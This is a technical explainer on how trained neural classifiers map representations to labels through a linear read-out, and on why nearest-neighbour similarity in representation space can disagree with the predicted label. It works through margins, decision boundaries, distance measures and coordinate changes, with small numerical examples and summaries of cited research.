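# Similarity in a neural network's representation space and the labels it assigns

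## Representations, labels and distances in a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "red fox" or "cello", or a scanned digit as one of the numerals from 0 to 9. Many classifiers of images and text are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training algorithm runs through a large set of cases that people have already labeled and changes the parameters little by little until the network's output mostly matches those labels.

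Before assigning a class, the network turns each case into several lists of numbers. Two cases are similar in the network's representation space if their lists nearly match, and a common way to explain a prediction is to show the training cases whose lists are closest to those of the case being classified. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, date this idea to the 1990s. Closeness is separate from the label, though, so two close cases can have different labels.

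### From image to label

Inception-ResNet-v2 is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes for a 2012 competition. It takes a photograph as a list of pixel values, $x$. In *Density estimation in representation space to predict model uncertainty*, Ramalho and Miranda (2019) write the computation as a chain that starts with $r_0 = x$, then computes $r_1$ from $r_0$, $r_2$ from $r_1$, and so on. Each step is a layer, and the list of numbers it outputs (its activations) is that layer's representation of the photograph. The last hidden layer, or penultimate layer, represents the photograph as 1,536 numbers, written $h$.

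What remains is short. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, describe it as a linear classifier sitting on top of $h$. This is the read-out. It holds a row of weights $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for every class $c$, and it computes a score for each class:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c, \qquad \text{or for all classes at once,} \quad z = Wh + b.$$

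In words: multiply each number in $h$ by the class's weight for it, add up the products, add the offset. The scores $z_c$ are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit. A further function, the softmax, converts logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

People usually read softmax outputs as probabilities, but Papernot and Frosst warn in *How to know when machine learning does not know* that they are unreliable estimates of confidence. The softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it never changes the predicted label.

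A large language model ends with the same kind of step. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) as a classification over the whole vocabulary, with 151,936 classes for the model Qwen-3.

### What each step keeps and discards

Researchers can test what information a representation retains by trying to rebuild the image from it. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) reports such reconstructions for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. Reconstructions from the first few layers are almost exact. Those from deeper layers are fuzzier, and those from the layers of 4,096 numbers near the output are composed of similar parts that no longer match the original in detail. Even the 1,000 logits retain some traces of the particular photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015),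 in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, recovered colours and rough contours from the class probabilities alone.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues got much sharper pictures by training a second network to generate images from logits. The reconstructions generally preserved colour, texture and background, but not left-right orientation, exact positions or the number of objects of a class (such as hockey players or dogs). Teterwak and colleagues suggest that orientation and position may be lost because training included altered copies of the images, which would teach the classifier to ignore such changes. An image generator can fill gaps with plausible detail of its own, so a background that matches the original is better evidence of what the logits retain than a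 picture that looks real.

The read-out discards some of the information in $h$. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) treats it as typical for $h$ to have many more numbers than there are classes. In Inception-ResNet-v2, the read-out maps 1,536 numbers to 1,000 logits, so $h$ can move in at least 536 independent directions without changing any logit. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) constructs a small example with two hidden coordinates, where the read-out gives the second a weight of zero, so differences along it don't affect the logit. The softmax discards further information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predicted label retains only which logit was largest.

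The network also loses information before the read-out. The map from pixels to the last hidden layer is not one-to-one, as *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) points out, so different images can have the same representation $h$.

Each layer computes a different list of numbers, so each has its own representation space. Two cases can be neighbours in one layer's space and far apart in the next, so "the most similar training case" is defined only for a specified layer. *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (Frosst, Papernot and Hinton, 2019) measured how close pairs of the same class lie compared with pairs of different classes, at each layer in the final block of a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). After a sharp early drop, the mixing of classes rose again in the block's lower layers as training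 went on, while the classes kept separating in its output layer. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) looked up the 75 nearest training cases at each layer and found that these neighbours had fewer different labels in layers closer to the output.

### Margin and decision boundary

A small network illustrates the remaining definitions. In it, $h$ has two numbers, and the two classes, A and B, have weights $w_A = (1, 0)$ and $w_B = (0, 1)$ and no offsets. The logit for A is therefore the first number in $h$, and the logit for B is the second. A case with $h = (4, 3)$ has logits 4 and 3, predicted label A, and softmax values of about 0.73 and 0.27.

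The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up:

$$\text{margin} = z_{\hat y} - \max_{c \neq \hat y} z_c,$$

where $\hat y$ stands for the predicted label. For the case at $(4, 3)$ it is 1. Where the margin is zero, the top two classes tie, and the set of all such points is the decision boundary. Liang and colleagues give its equation in representation space. Classes $m$ and $n$ tie where

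$$(w_m - w_n) \cdot h + (b_m - b_n) = 0,$$

and this piece belongs to the boundary wherever no third class scores higher. The equation describes a flat surface. In the miniature network it is the line on which the two numbers in $h$ are equal, with A on one side and B on the other. Traced back to pixel space, the same boundary is generally curved, since all the layers in between bend it.

"Margin" has several meanings in this literature. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, complains that authors use it interchangeably for a difference between output scores, a distance to the boundary in input space, and a distance to the boundary in a hidden layer. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls the first "logit margin" and the second "margin". *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018)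 defines the distance to the boundary as the size of the smallest displacement of the point that produces a tie between two classes' scores.

In the penultimate layer a simple formula connects logits and distance, because the read-out is linear. The distance from $h$ to the surface on which $m$ and $n$ tie is

$$\frac{|z_m - z_n|}{\lVert w_m - w_n \rVert}.$$

For $(4, 3)$, the distance to the boundary is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. With more than two classes, the class with the second-highest logit may not be the one whose boundary is nearest, because the formula's denominator differs between pairs of classes. In earlier layers, the corresponding formula uses gradients instead of weights and is only an approximation. Mouton cites work that found this approximation poor in some cases.

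### Three formulas for similarity

None of this has yet compared one case with another. *Retrieval-augmented in-context learning for multimodal large language models in disease classification* (2025), where the task is to pick stored medical examples that resemble a new one, lists the usual formulas side by side. For two representations $u$ and $v$, the three basic ones are

$$\text{Euclidean distance: } \lVert u - v \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2}$$

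$$\text{dot product: } u \cdot v = \textstyle\sum_i u_i v_i$$

$$\text{cosine similarity: } \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, and small values mean similar cases. For the other two measures, large values mean similar cases. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) explains that cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors, not their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1.

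The vectors $u = (4, 3)$ and $v = (3, 4)$ have a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, and a dot product of $12 + 12 = 24$. Both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. Doubling $v$ to $(6, 8)$ increases the distance to about 5.39, so the pair is less alike by that measure. The dot product doubles to 48, so the pair is more alike by that one, and the cosine stays at 0.96.

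Distance and cosine no longer disagree if every vector has length 1. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) states that one minus the cosine then equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so both put neighbours in the same order. Scaled to length 1, the original pair becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Their squared distance is 0.08, and half of that is 0.04, which equals $1 - 0.96$. Hidden layers do not in general produce vectors of length 1.

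The read-out takes the dot product of $h$ with each class's weight vector and does not compare $h$ with stored cases. In the miniature network, $(4, 3)$ receives label A and $(3, 4)$ receives label B, although their cosine similarity is 0.96.

### Which class is a case closest to?

The question sounds as if it had one answer. It has at least three readings, each with its own calculation.

To find the class of the nearest single case, one stores the representations of the training cases, measures the distance from the new case to each, and picks the closest, called the nearest neighbour. The search is practical even for large datasets. Ramalho and Miranda needed about 5 gigabytes to store the last representations of all 1.2 million ImageNet training images. Many methods instead take the nearest $k$ cases and count their labels.

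Or the question may concern classes as wholes. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) defines the class mean as the average representation of the training cases in a class,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{|D_c|} \sum_{x_i \in D_c} h(x_i),$$

where $D_c$ is the set of those cases. The closest class is then the one whose mean has the smallest distance to $h$.

The last reading concerns which side of the decision boundary the case lies on. The read-out determines this, and its output is by definition the predicted label.

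Suppose the miniature network has two training cases of class A, at $(9, 3)$ and $(7, 1)$, and two of class B, at $(3, 4)$ and $(1, 10)$. The read-out labels all four correctly. For a new case at $(4, 3)$, the nearest neighbour is the B case at $(3, 4)$, which is 1.41 away, while the nearest A case is 3.61 away. The class means are $(8, 2)$ for A and $(2, 7)$ for B, at distances of 4.12 and 4.47, so the nearest mean is A's. The new case is also on A's side of the boundary, so the read-out labels it A. If the outlying B case moves from $(1, 10)$ to $(1, 8)$ and the read-out stays the same, the mean of B shifts to $(2, 6)$, which is 3.61 from the new case, and B's mean becomes the nearest. The predicted label is still A, with the same margin.

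A little algebra shows how the nearest-mean rule relates to the read-out. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert h - \mu_c \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 - 2\,\mu_c \cdot h + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest class mean is the one with the largest value of $\mu_c \cdot h - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$. This expression has the form of a logit, with the class mean as the weights and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$ as the offset. Choosing the nearest mean is therefore also a linear read-out, but its weights are class averages instead of values learned in training. The nearest-mean rule and the network's own read-out can coincide, and Papyan and colleagues found that they approach each other late in training. The nearest-neighbour rule can't be written in this linear form, because it depends on where individual cases lie.

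### Annotated and predicted labels

"A case of the other class" is also ambiguous, because each training case has both an annotated label, recorded in the dataset, and a predicted label, which the network computes. Ramalho and Miranda write these as $y$ and $\hat y$. Their measure of agreement counts the neighbours whose annotated label matches the new case's predicted label, and they found less agreement around images that the network misclassified. Yadav and Chaudhuri make the same kind of comparison with a single neighbour.

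A training case's annotation and the network's prediction for it usually match, because training pushes the prediction towards the annotation. Ramalho and Miranda note, however, that training often stops before the error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues kept training their networks long after the classification error had nearly vanished, but they counted a training set as fully fitted at 99.6% accuracy on ImageNet and 99.9% on the other datasets, because some of these datasets contain mislabelled images. Suppose the network predicts A for a new case and also for a neighbour annotated B. The network has then treated the two alike, and its prediction conflicts only with the neighbour's annotation. The case is harder if the neighbour's annotation and prediction are both B, because the network has then given different labels to two cases that it represents similarly.

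A new input's nearest training cases in representation space can have a different label from the one the network assigns to it. *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) shows a handwritten digit annotated 9 that a small network misclassified, even though its nearest training cases at one hidden layer were all nines. At the next layer, they were a mixture of nines and fives. This is one digit in one network, so it shows only that such cases occur.

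A network can output class A for a case whose nearest neighbours are all annotated and predicted as B. This happens within the miniature network's penultimate layer, from which the read-out computes the label, so the phenomenon does not depend on a comparison between layers.

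## Why a case can lie nearer to the other class than to its own

A short argument seems to rule out a nearest neighbour with a different label:

1. Cases with nearby representations are alike to the network.
2. The network gives like cases the same label.
3. So a case's nearest neighbour has the same label as the case.

Schneider (2023), in *Improving Classifier Decision Boundaries Using Nearest Neighbors*, comes close to making this argument. The paper describes neighbours from a layer near the output as "very similar" according to the classifier, and each class as a dense cluster, with the decision boundary running through the sparse space between clusters. To test this, Schneider took three ImageNet networks and counted how many of each test image's three nearest training images shared its class. The count tended to fall as the neighbours got farther away, with correlations between −0.29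 and −0.49. Misclassified images were also farther from their neighbours than correctly classified ones, but only by 0.7% to 9% on average. These results support the description as a general tendency, but leave plenty of room for exceptions.

### Identical and nearly identical representations

Two photographs must get the same label if they have exactly the same representation at some layer and the later layers receive no other input. The later layers then do the same arithmetic on the same numbers, so they produce the same logits.

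Nearly identical representations are guaranteed to have similar scores, but not the same label. If $h$ moves by a distance $\varepsilon$ in the penultimate layer, the difference between the logits of classes $m$ and $n$ changes by at most $\lVert w_m - w_n \rVert\,\varepsilon$. The label, however, depends only on whether that difference is above or below zero. A case with a logit difference of 0.001 therefore gets the same label as a case with a difference of 50, but a different label from a case with a difference of −0.001.

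Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same language models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round numbers differently. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so without rounding the two runs would have produced the same text. For the small model TinyLlama, the texts diverged on 59 of 100 maths problems. In those 59 cases, the median margin was about 0.00001, and in 30 of them the top two logits were exactly tied in BF16. In matched problems where the texts agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it didn't.

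The small difference in $h$ is only part of the cause, because the read-out's arithmetic also differs between the two formats. Du and colleagues recomputed the read-out at higher precision whenever the margin fell below 0.001. On one type of processor, this raised the share of prompts with identical output by 22 to 36 percentage points, but the outputs still differed on many prompts.

### Distance along and across the read-out direction

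Euclidean distance is an imperfect measure of how similarly the network treats two cases, because it counts every difference between their representations, while the read-out uses only some of those differences.

With two classes, the label depends on whether $z_A - z_B$ is positive or negative, and $h$ enters that difference only through its dot product with $w_A - w_B$. Write $v = w_A - w_B$ for the read-out direction, and $\hat v = v / \lVert v \rVert$ for the same direction scaled to length 1. Any difference between two representations $h$ and $h'$ splits into a part along $\hat v$ and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

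$$\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\left(\hat v \cdot (h - h')\right)^2}_{\text{along}} + \underbrace{\lVert P(h - h') \rVert^2}_{\text{across}}, \qquad P = I - \hat v \hat v^{\top}.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the component along $\hat v$ and keeps the rest. *Dynamics to decision* applies this split to the effect of very small changes to an input, but the algebra holds for any two cases, however far apart.

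If the two cases differ by an amount $a$ along the read-out direction, their values of $z_A - z_B$ differ by $\lVert v \rVert\,a$. Any difference perpendicular to that direction has no effect on the margin, so two cases can be a thousand units apart perpendicular to it and have the same margin, while two cases only 0.01 apart along it can have different labels. Euclidean distance is computed from the sum of the squares of these two components, so the distance alone doesn't determine how much of the difference lies along the read-out direction.

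So "alike" has two meanings in the argument. If it means close in Euclidean distance, nearby cases are alike by definition, but they may still differ in the one quantity that determines the label. If it means close along the read-out direction, alike cases have similar scores, but they can be far apart in Euclidean distance.

A representation can move mostly in directions that the read-out does not use. In the two-coordinate example from *Dynamics to decision*, the read-out does not use the second hidden coordinate. Near the boundary, a small change to the input moves the representation almost entirely along the read-out direction. One unit away from the boundary, the same change moves the representation about twice as far, but only 4% of the squared movement is along the read-out direction. The example was constructed to show this effect, so the 4% is not an estimate for any real network.

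With more classes, each pair has its own read-out direction $w_m - w_n$, and together these directions may span the whole space. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, consider ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 numbers in its penultimate layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes. Because it has more classes than coordinates, its logits can retain everything in $h$. Yet the highest softmax probability is a single number, and Shin and Kim point out that at any given $h$, a tiny step changes it only to the extent that the step has a component along one particular direction. Tiny steps in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it almost unchanged. The same is true of the margin between the top two classes, but only locally, since a long enough step in one of the perpendicular directions can lift a third class above both.

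### Five cases and one prediction

For example, let $h$ have two coordinates, and let the read-out have weights $w_A = (0, 1)$ and $w_B = (0, 0)$ and no offsets. Then $z_A - z_B$ is the second coordinate, so the label is A when that coordinate is positive, and the first coordinate has no effect. The training set has three A cases and two B cases, and the read-out labels all five correctly. The new case is $x = (4, 0.4)$, and its predicted label is A.

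| Training case | Label | Distance from $x$ | Part along | Part across | Cosine with $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | A | 4.05 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.10 |
| (1, 1.2) | A | 3.10 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.71 |
| (−1, 0.8) | A | 5.02 | 0.4 | 5 | −0.71 |
| (4, −0.4) | B | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.98 |
| (5, −0.6) | B | 1.41 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.98 |

Both B cases are closer to $x$ than any A case is. The nearest B case is 0.8 away and the nearest A case about 3.1. The mean of B, $(4.5, -0.5)$, is also closer, at about 1.03, than the mean of A, $(0, 1)$, at about 4.05. Cosine similarity is higher for B as well. A person who saw only these numbers would probably guess that the network had labelled $x$ as B.

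Along the read-out direction alone, the order changes. The nearest A case is now 0.4 away and the nearest B case 0.8. The A case in question is $(-1, 0.8)$, which has the largest Euclidean distance of all five. Almost all of that distance comes from the first coordinate, which the read-out ignores. (Dividing every first coordinate by 10 would make an A case the nearest neighbour of $x$ without changing any label.)

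A case can be nearer to the other class even along the read-out direction, so discarding the part across that direction doesn't always give neighbours that agree with the label. In the earlier miniature network, the new case was $(4, 3)$, the nearest B case was $(3, 4)$, and the read-out direction was $(1, -1)$. Those two cases differ only along the read-out direction, by 1.41. The nearest A case, at $(7, 1)$, is 3.54 away along that direction and 0.71 across it. The B case is nearer along the read-out direction because the new case is just inside A's side of the boundary and the B case is just outside it, while the A cases are much deeper inside.

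### How close a differently labelled case can be

Two cases with different predicted labels can't be arbitrarily close unless both are close to the boundary. Write $d(h)$ for the distance from $h$ to the nearest point on the decision boundary. If $h$ and $h'$ have different predicted labels, then

$$\lVert h - h' \rVert \ge d(h) + d(h').$$

The bound comes from the straight line between $h$ and $h'$, which starts in one label's region and ends in another's. The line must leave the first region at some boundary point $p$ and enter the final region at some boundary point $q$, which is either $p$ itself or farther along. The stretch from $h$ to $p$ is at least $d(h)$ long, because no boundary point is closer to $h$ than that, and the stretch from $q$ to $h'$ is at least $d(h')$ long for the same reason. The two stretches don't overlap, so the whole line is at least $d(h) + d(h')$ long. This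 argument doesn't require a flat boundary or only two classes, so the bound also holds in earlier layers, with distances measured to the boundary in that layer.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses the same crossing to find points on the boundary. The method starts with two points from opposite classes, checks the label at their midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and repeats. If the starting points are at most 1 apart, ten halvings give a point within 0.001 of the boundary.

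In the five-case example, $x$ and the B case at $(4, -0.4)$ are each 0.4 from the boundary, on opposite sides. The bound is 0.8, and the actual distance is also 0.8 because the line between the two cases meets the boundary at a right angle. For the B case at $(5, -0.6)$, the bound is 1.0 but the actual distance is 1.41, because the line from $x$ to that case crosses the boundary at a slant.

The bound implies a limited form of the claim that like cases get the same label, namely that any point closer to $h$ than $d(h)$ has the same predicted label as $h$. In the penultimate layer, $d(h)$ is the smallest distance from $h$ to a surface on which the predicted class ties with another class. For $x$ this radius is 0.4, but the nearest training case is 0.8 away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The argument's conclusion wrongly moves from "near" to "nearest", since the nearest stored case may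 not be close.

No corresponding limit applies to cases that share a label. If the A case at $(-1, 0.8)$ moves to $(-1000, 0.8)$, its logits, its margin and its distance to the boundary all stay the same, while its distance from $x$ grows from about 5 to 1,004. The other two A cases could move just as far. The read-out would still label everything correctly, and $x$ would still get label A, with no A case within hundreds of units. (Some networks use functions that keep each coordinate between fixed values, such as −1 and 1. This does limit the distance between two cases, but it limits it equally for every pair, whatever their labels.)

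Cases with different labels must be some distance apart, but that distance can be tiny if both lie near the boundary. Sharing a label doesn't limit how far apart two cases can be. Depending on how the cases are arranged, a case can therefore be closer to one across the boundary than to any stored case of its own class. Frosst and colleagues call the mixing of classes in a layer "entanglement". If it is very low, every case is closer to its own class than to any other, and a nearest-neighbour rule classifies accurately. A linear read-out has a much weaker requirement, since it can separate two classes perfectly as long as a flat surface fits between them.

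The bound also means that a case with a differently labelled neighbour 0.8 away is at most 0.8 from the boundary. But a case can be close to the boundary without being close to a differently labelled training case, because the boundary may run through a region with no training cases on the far side. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, therefore measured a representation's estimated distance to the boundary separately from its distance to its 20th-nearest example of the runner-up class. They then moved representations step by step towards the runner-up class until the label changed or the search ran out of steps. Some searches that changed the label ended near examples of the new class, and others ended where such examples were sparse. The two distances together predicted the outcome of a search better than the distance to the boundary alone.

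Gemou and colleagues also trained several read-outs on the same frozen representations, so the distances between cases did not change. Changing the strength of a penalty on large weights still moved the boundary, which shifted the average distance from a case to the boundary, while accuracy stayed nearly constant. The distances between cases therefore do not determine where the boundary lies, even for read-outs that are about equally accurate.

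### How later layers enlarge a small difference

After the penultimate layer, only the read-out remains to determine a case's label. At an earlier layer, there is a further reason for a mismatch, because the remaining layers can still change how far apart two cases are. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes how, in image classifiers, each image's neighbourhood at first contains members of different classes, but by the end the network has mapped images of the same class close together. The layers in between therefore have to separate some images that started out as neighbours.

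For a small difference $\delta$ between two cases, each layer acts approximately like multiplication by a matrix, the layer's Jacobian, which lists how much each output number changes when each input number changes. After several layers the difference is approximately

$$\delta_{\text{out}} \approx J_L \cdots J_2 J_1\, \delta_{\text{in}}.$$

Each layer's matrix can stretch the difference between two cases in some directions and shrink it in others, and these effects multiply across layers. Suppose that in the five-case example, five further layers come before the penultimate layer's output, each doubling the second coordinate and leaving the first unchanged. Before those layers, $x$ is at $(4, 0.0125)$ and its B neighbour is at $(4, -0.0125)$, so they are 0.025 apart and their cosine similarity is above 0.9999. The five doublings multiply the gap by 32, to 0.8, and the read-out assigns the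 two cases different labels.

Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, measured this growth in trained networks. For each input, they computed the average rate per layer at which the most strongly stretched small difference grows or shrinks. A difference that doubles at every layer has a rate of $\ln 2$, about 0.69. On a toy problem with two classes of points in a plane, separated by a circular boundary, the highest rates formed ridges along the boundary. The ridges were sharpest in narrow networks with many layers, and deeper networks could distinguish inputs that were closer together. In a network of 16 hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, the rates were very small or negative at the centre of each digit's cluster, so small differences there either barely grew or shrank. The rates were higher between clusters, and test images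 with higher rates were misclassified more often. When Storm and colleagues altered a 9 step by step towards a 4, the rate rose as the image approached the boundary and fell again on the other side.

In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a related pattern using a different measure, how much the hidden layers magnify a small patch of input space. In simple two-dimensional tasks, training increased this magnification along the decision boundary. They report similar behaviour in deeper networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10.

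The pattern has exceptions. Storm and colleagues saw the ridges fade as they made the layers wider, and suggest that wide networks separate the classes by spreading inputs out in a space with many dimensions. *Dynamics to decision* proves that the training objective also matters, using a model of two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread. Training the logit to minimise squared error, the objective in Storm and colleagues' toy problem, makes it most sensitive at the boundary. Training with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, gives the same boundary but makes the logit equally sensitive everywhere. In an experiment with a small network trained on two interlocking crescents of points, 924 of 4,813 test points (19%) had more stretching in the hidden layer than the nearest point on the boundary. The five doublings show that a label can change without any extra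 stretching at the boundary, since they stretch every difference in the second coordinate equally.

At the first layer, the pixels, an image can be close to the decision boundary in many directions at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and searched for the smallest change to each that would alter its label, then the next smallest at right angles to it, continuing for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next, and in a network with ordinary training the changes became visible only beyond about the 50th. These altered images came from an optimisation procedure, and the nearest real photograph of another class may be much farther away than the boundary.

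## How the choice of coordinates and distance changes the nearest case

In the five-case example, dividing every first coordinate by 10 gives the new case a different nearest neighbour. The labels stay the same because the read-out ignores that coordinate. Many other changes of coordinates can also change the nearest neighbour without changing the labels, including many that alter coordinates the read-out uses.

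### Changing the coordinates but not the outputs

Take any invertible matrix $D$, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, $D^{-1}$, exactly undoes. Replace each representation $h$ by $Dh$ and the weights $W$ by $WD^{-1}$. The logits become

$$(WD^{-1})(Dh) + b = W(D^{-1}D)h + b = Wh + b,$$

which are the old logits. This holds for every input, so all probabilities, predicted labels and margins stay the same too. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) states the same result for the last layer of a language model. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) allows one more change: subtracting a fixed vector from every token's weights also preserves the probabilities, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount.

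Distances and angles generally do change. After the replacement, the squared distance between $u$ and $v$ is

$$\lVert Du - Dv \rVert^2 = (u-v)^{\top} G\,(u-v), \qquad G = D^{\top}D,$$

and the cosine similarity is

$$\frac{u^{\top} G v}{\sqrt{u^{\top} G u}\,\sqrt{v^{\top} G v}}.$$

The matrix $G$ sets how much a difference in each direction counts toward the distance. If $D$ is a rotation or a reflection, $G$ is the identity matrix and the distances stay the same. If $D$ also multiplies every vector by the same number, all distances change by the same factor and each case keeps its nearest neighbour. Any other $D$ stretches some directions more than others, which can change the order of the neighbours.

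In the five-case example, let $D$ multiply the first coordinate by 0.1 and leave the second unchanged. The new case moves from $(4, 0.4)$ to $(0.4, 0.4)$. The nearest A case is now 0.64 away, while the nearest B case is still 0.8 away because it differs from the new case only in the second coordinate. The nearest case therefore changes from B to A, as it does for any factor below about 0.14. The nearest class mean also changes from B to A, with A's mean 0.72 away and B's 0.90. Cosine similarity with the new case is now at least 0.61 for every A case and at most 0 for both B cases. No prediction changes. Here the weights also stay the same, because $WD^{-1}$ multiplies the weights on the first coordinate by 10 and those weights are zero.

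The earlier miniature network shows that the same thing can happen when both coordinates matter. There $w_A = (1,0)$ and $w_B = (0,1)$, and the new case at $(4,3)$ is 1.41 from a B case at $(3,4)$ and 3.61 from an A case at $(7,1)$. Let

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WD^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -15 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new case moves to $(17, 0.3)$, the A case to $(17, 0.1)$ and the B case to $(18, 0.4)$. The A case is now 0.2 away and the B case about 1.0. The new weights still give the new case logits of $0.5 \times 17 - 15 \times 0.3 = 4$ and $10 \times 0.3 = 3$, so its margin is still 1. But its distance to the decision boundary drops from 0.71 to 0.04, because that distance depends on the coordinates, as the distances between cases do.

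$D$ multiplies all differences along one straight line by the same factor, so a B case on the line segment between the new case and an A case stays closer than the A case whatever $D$ is. But if the new case and two stored cases are not all on one line, the right $D$ can make either stored case the closer one. With more stored cases, $D$ can produce any order of neighbours as long as their differences from the new case are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Linear independence requires at least as many coordinates as stored cases. A layer of 1,536 numbers could meet that condition for a few hundred training images, but not for the 1.2 million in ImageNet.

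### How many neighbours change in trained networks

These examples have two coordinates and hand-picked matrices. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) applied the same replacement to trained networks. The paper is a single-author preprint and its networks are small. In each experiment, Cain looked up each case's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity before and after multiplying the hidden representations by an invertible $D$ and the final classifier's weights by $D^{-1}$.

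The first network was a two-layer classifier of handwritten digits, trained on the small Digits dataset. The largest change in any logit was about 0.000015, which is rounding error, and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two cases changed by 0.13 on average. The second network was a small convolutional network (a common type of image classifier), trained on CIFAR-10 for only five passes through the data, with a test accuracy of 68%. Its predictions also stayed the same, but its cosine similarities changed by 0.05 on average.

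Cain compares the two lists of neighbours with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.72 in both experiments. For Digits, Cain writes that roughly 28% of the neighbours changed, but this misreads the measure. If two lists of ten share $m$ cases, together they contain $20 - m$ different cases, so the overlap is $m/(20-m)$. An overlap of 0.72 therefore corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, and about 16% changed. (The average number shared can be lower if the overlap varies a lot between cases, but it would fall to 7.2 only if every case kept either all ten neighbours or none.)

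Cain then varied the strength of the distortion. The condition number of $D$ is its largest stretch in any direction divided by its smallest. A rotation, which has a condition number of 1, did not change the neighbours. At a condition number of 20, the predictions were still identical, but the overlap on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.63, or roughly 7.7 shared neighbours out of ten, and the single nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of cases.

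Cain counted changed neighbours but did not check whether their classes changed. For example, the nearest neighbour of a cat photograph may have changed from one cat to another. The 37% is therefore an upper limit on how often the nearest neighbour's class changed at that setting, and the true figure could be much lower.

### Cosine similarity in a recommender model

Cain chose the matrices after training. In some models, though, the training objective does not determine the coordinates. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) prove this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for a type of linear model used to recommend items such as films.

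The data form a table $X$ with a row for each user and a column for each item. The model approximates $X$ by $XAB^{\top}$. Each row of $XA$ is a user's vector, each row of $B$ is an item's vector, and the predicted score is their dot product. A classifier's read-out has the same form, with $h$ in place of the user's vector and $w_c$ in place of the item's.

Training usually adds a penalty on large numbers, called regularisation, which helps the model predict new data. Steck and colleagues compare two common versions:

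$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^{\top} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^{\top} \rVert^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\; \lVert X - XAB^{\top} \rVert^2 + \lambda \left( \lVert XA \rVert^2 + \lVert B \rVert^2 \right)$$

In the first, $A$ and $B$ appear only as the product $AB^{\top}$. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each coordinate by its own factor. Replacing $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$ does not change the product, so the fit and the penalty stay the same. Every rescaling of an optimal pair of matrices is therefore also optimal, but the cosines between items differ from one pair to the next.

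Suppose two items have vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, with a cosine of 0, and a user at $(2, 1)$ gets scores of 3 and 1 for them. If the first coordinate of every item is multiplied by 10 and that of every user is divided by 10, the user moves to $(0.2, 1)$ and still gets 3 and 1. But the items move to $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$, and their cosine rises to about 0.98. Steck and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the vectors have as many coordinates as there are items. One choice of the rescaling $D$ then makes the cosine between every two different items exactly zero.

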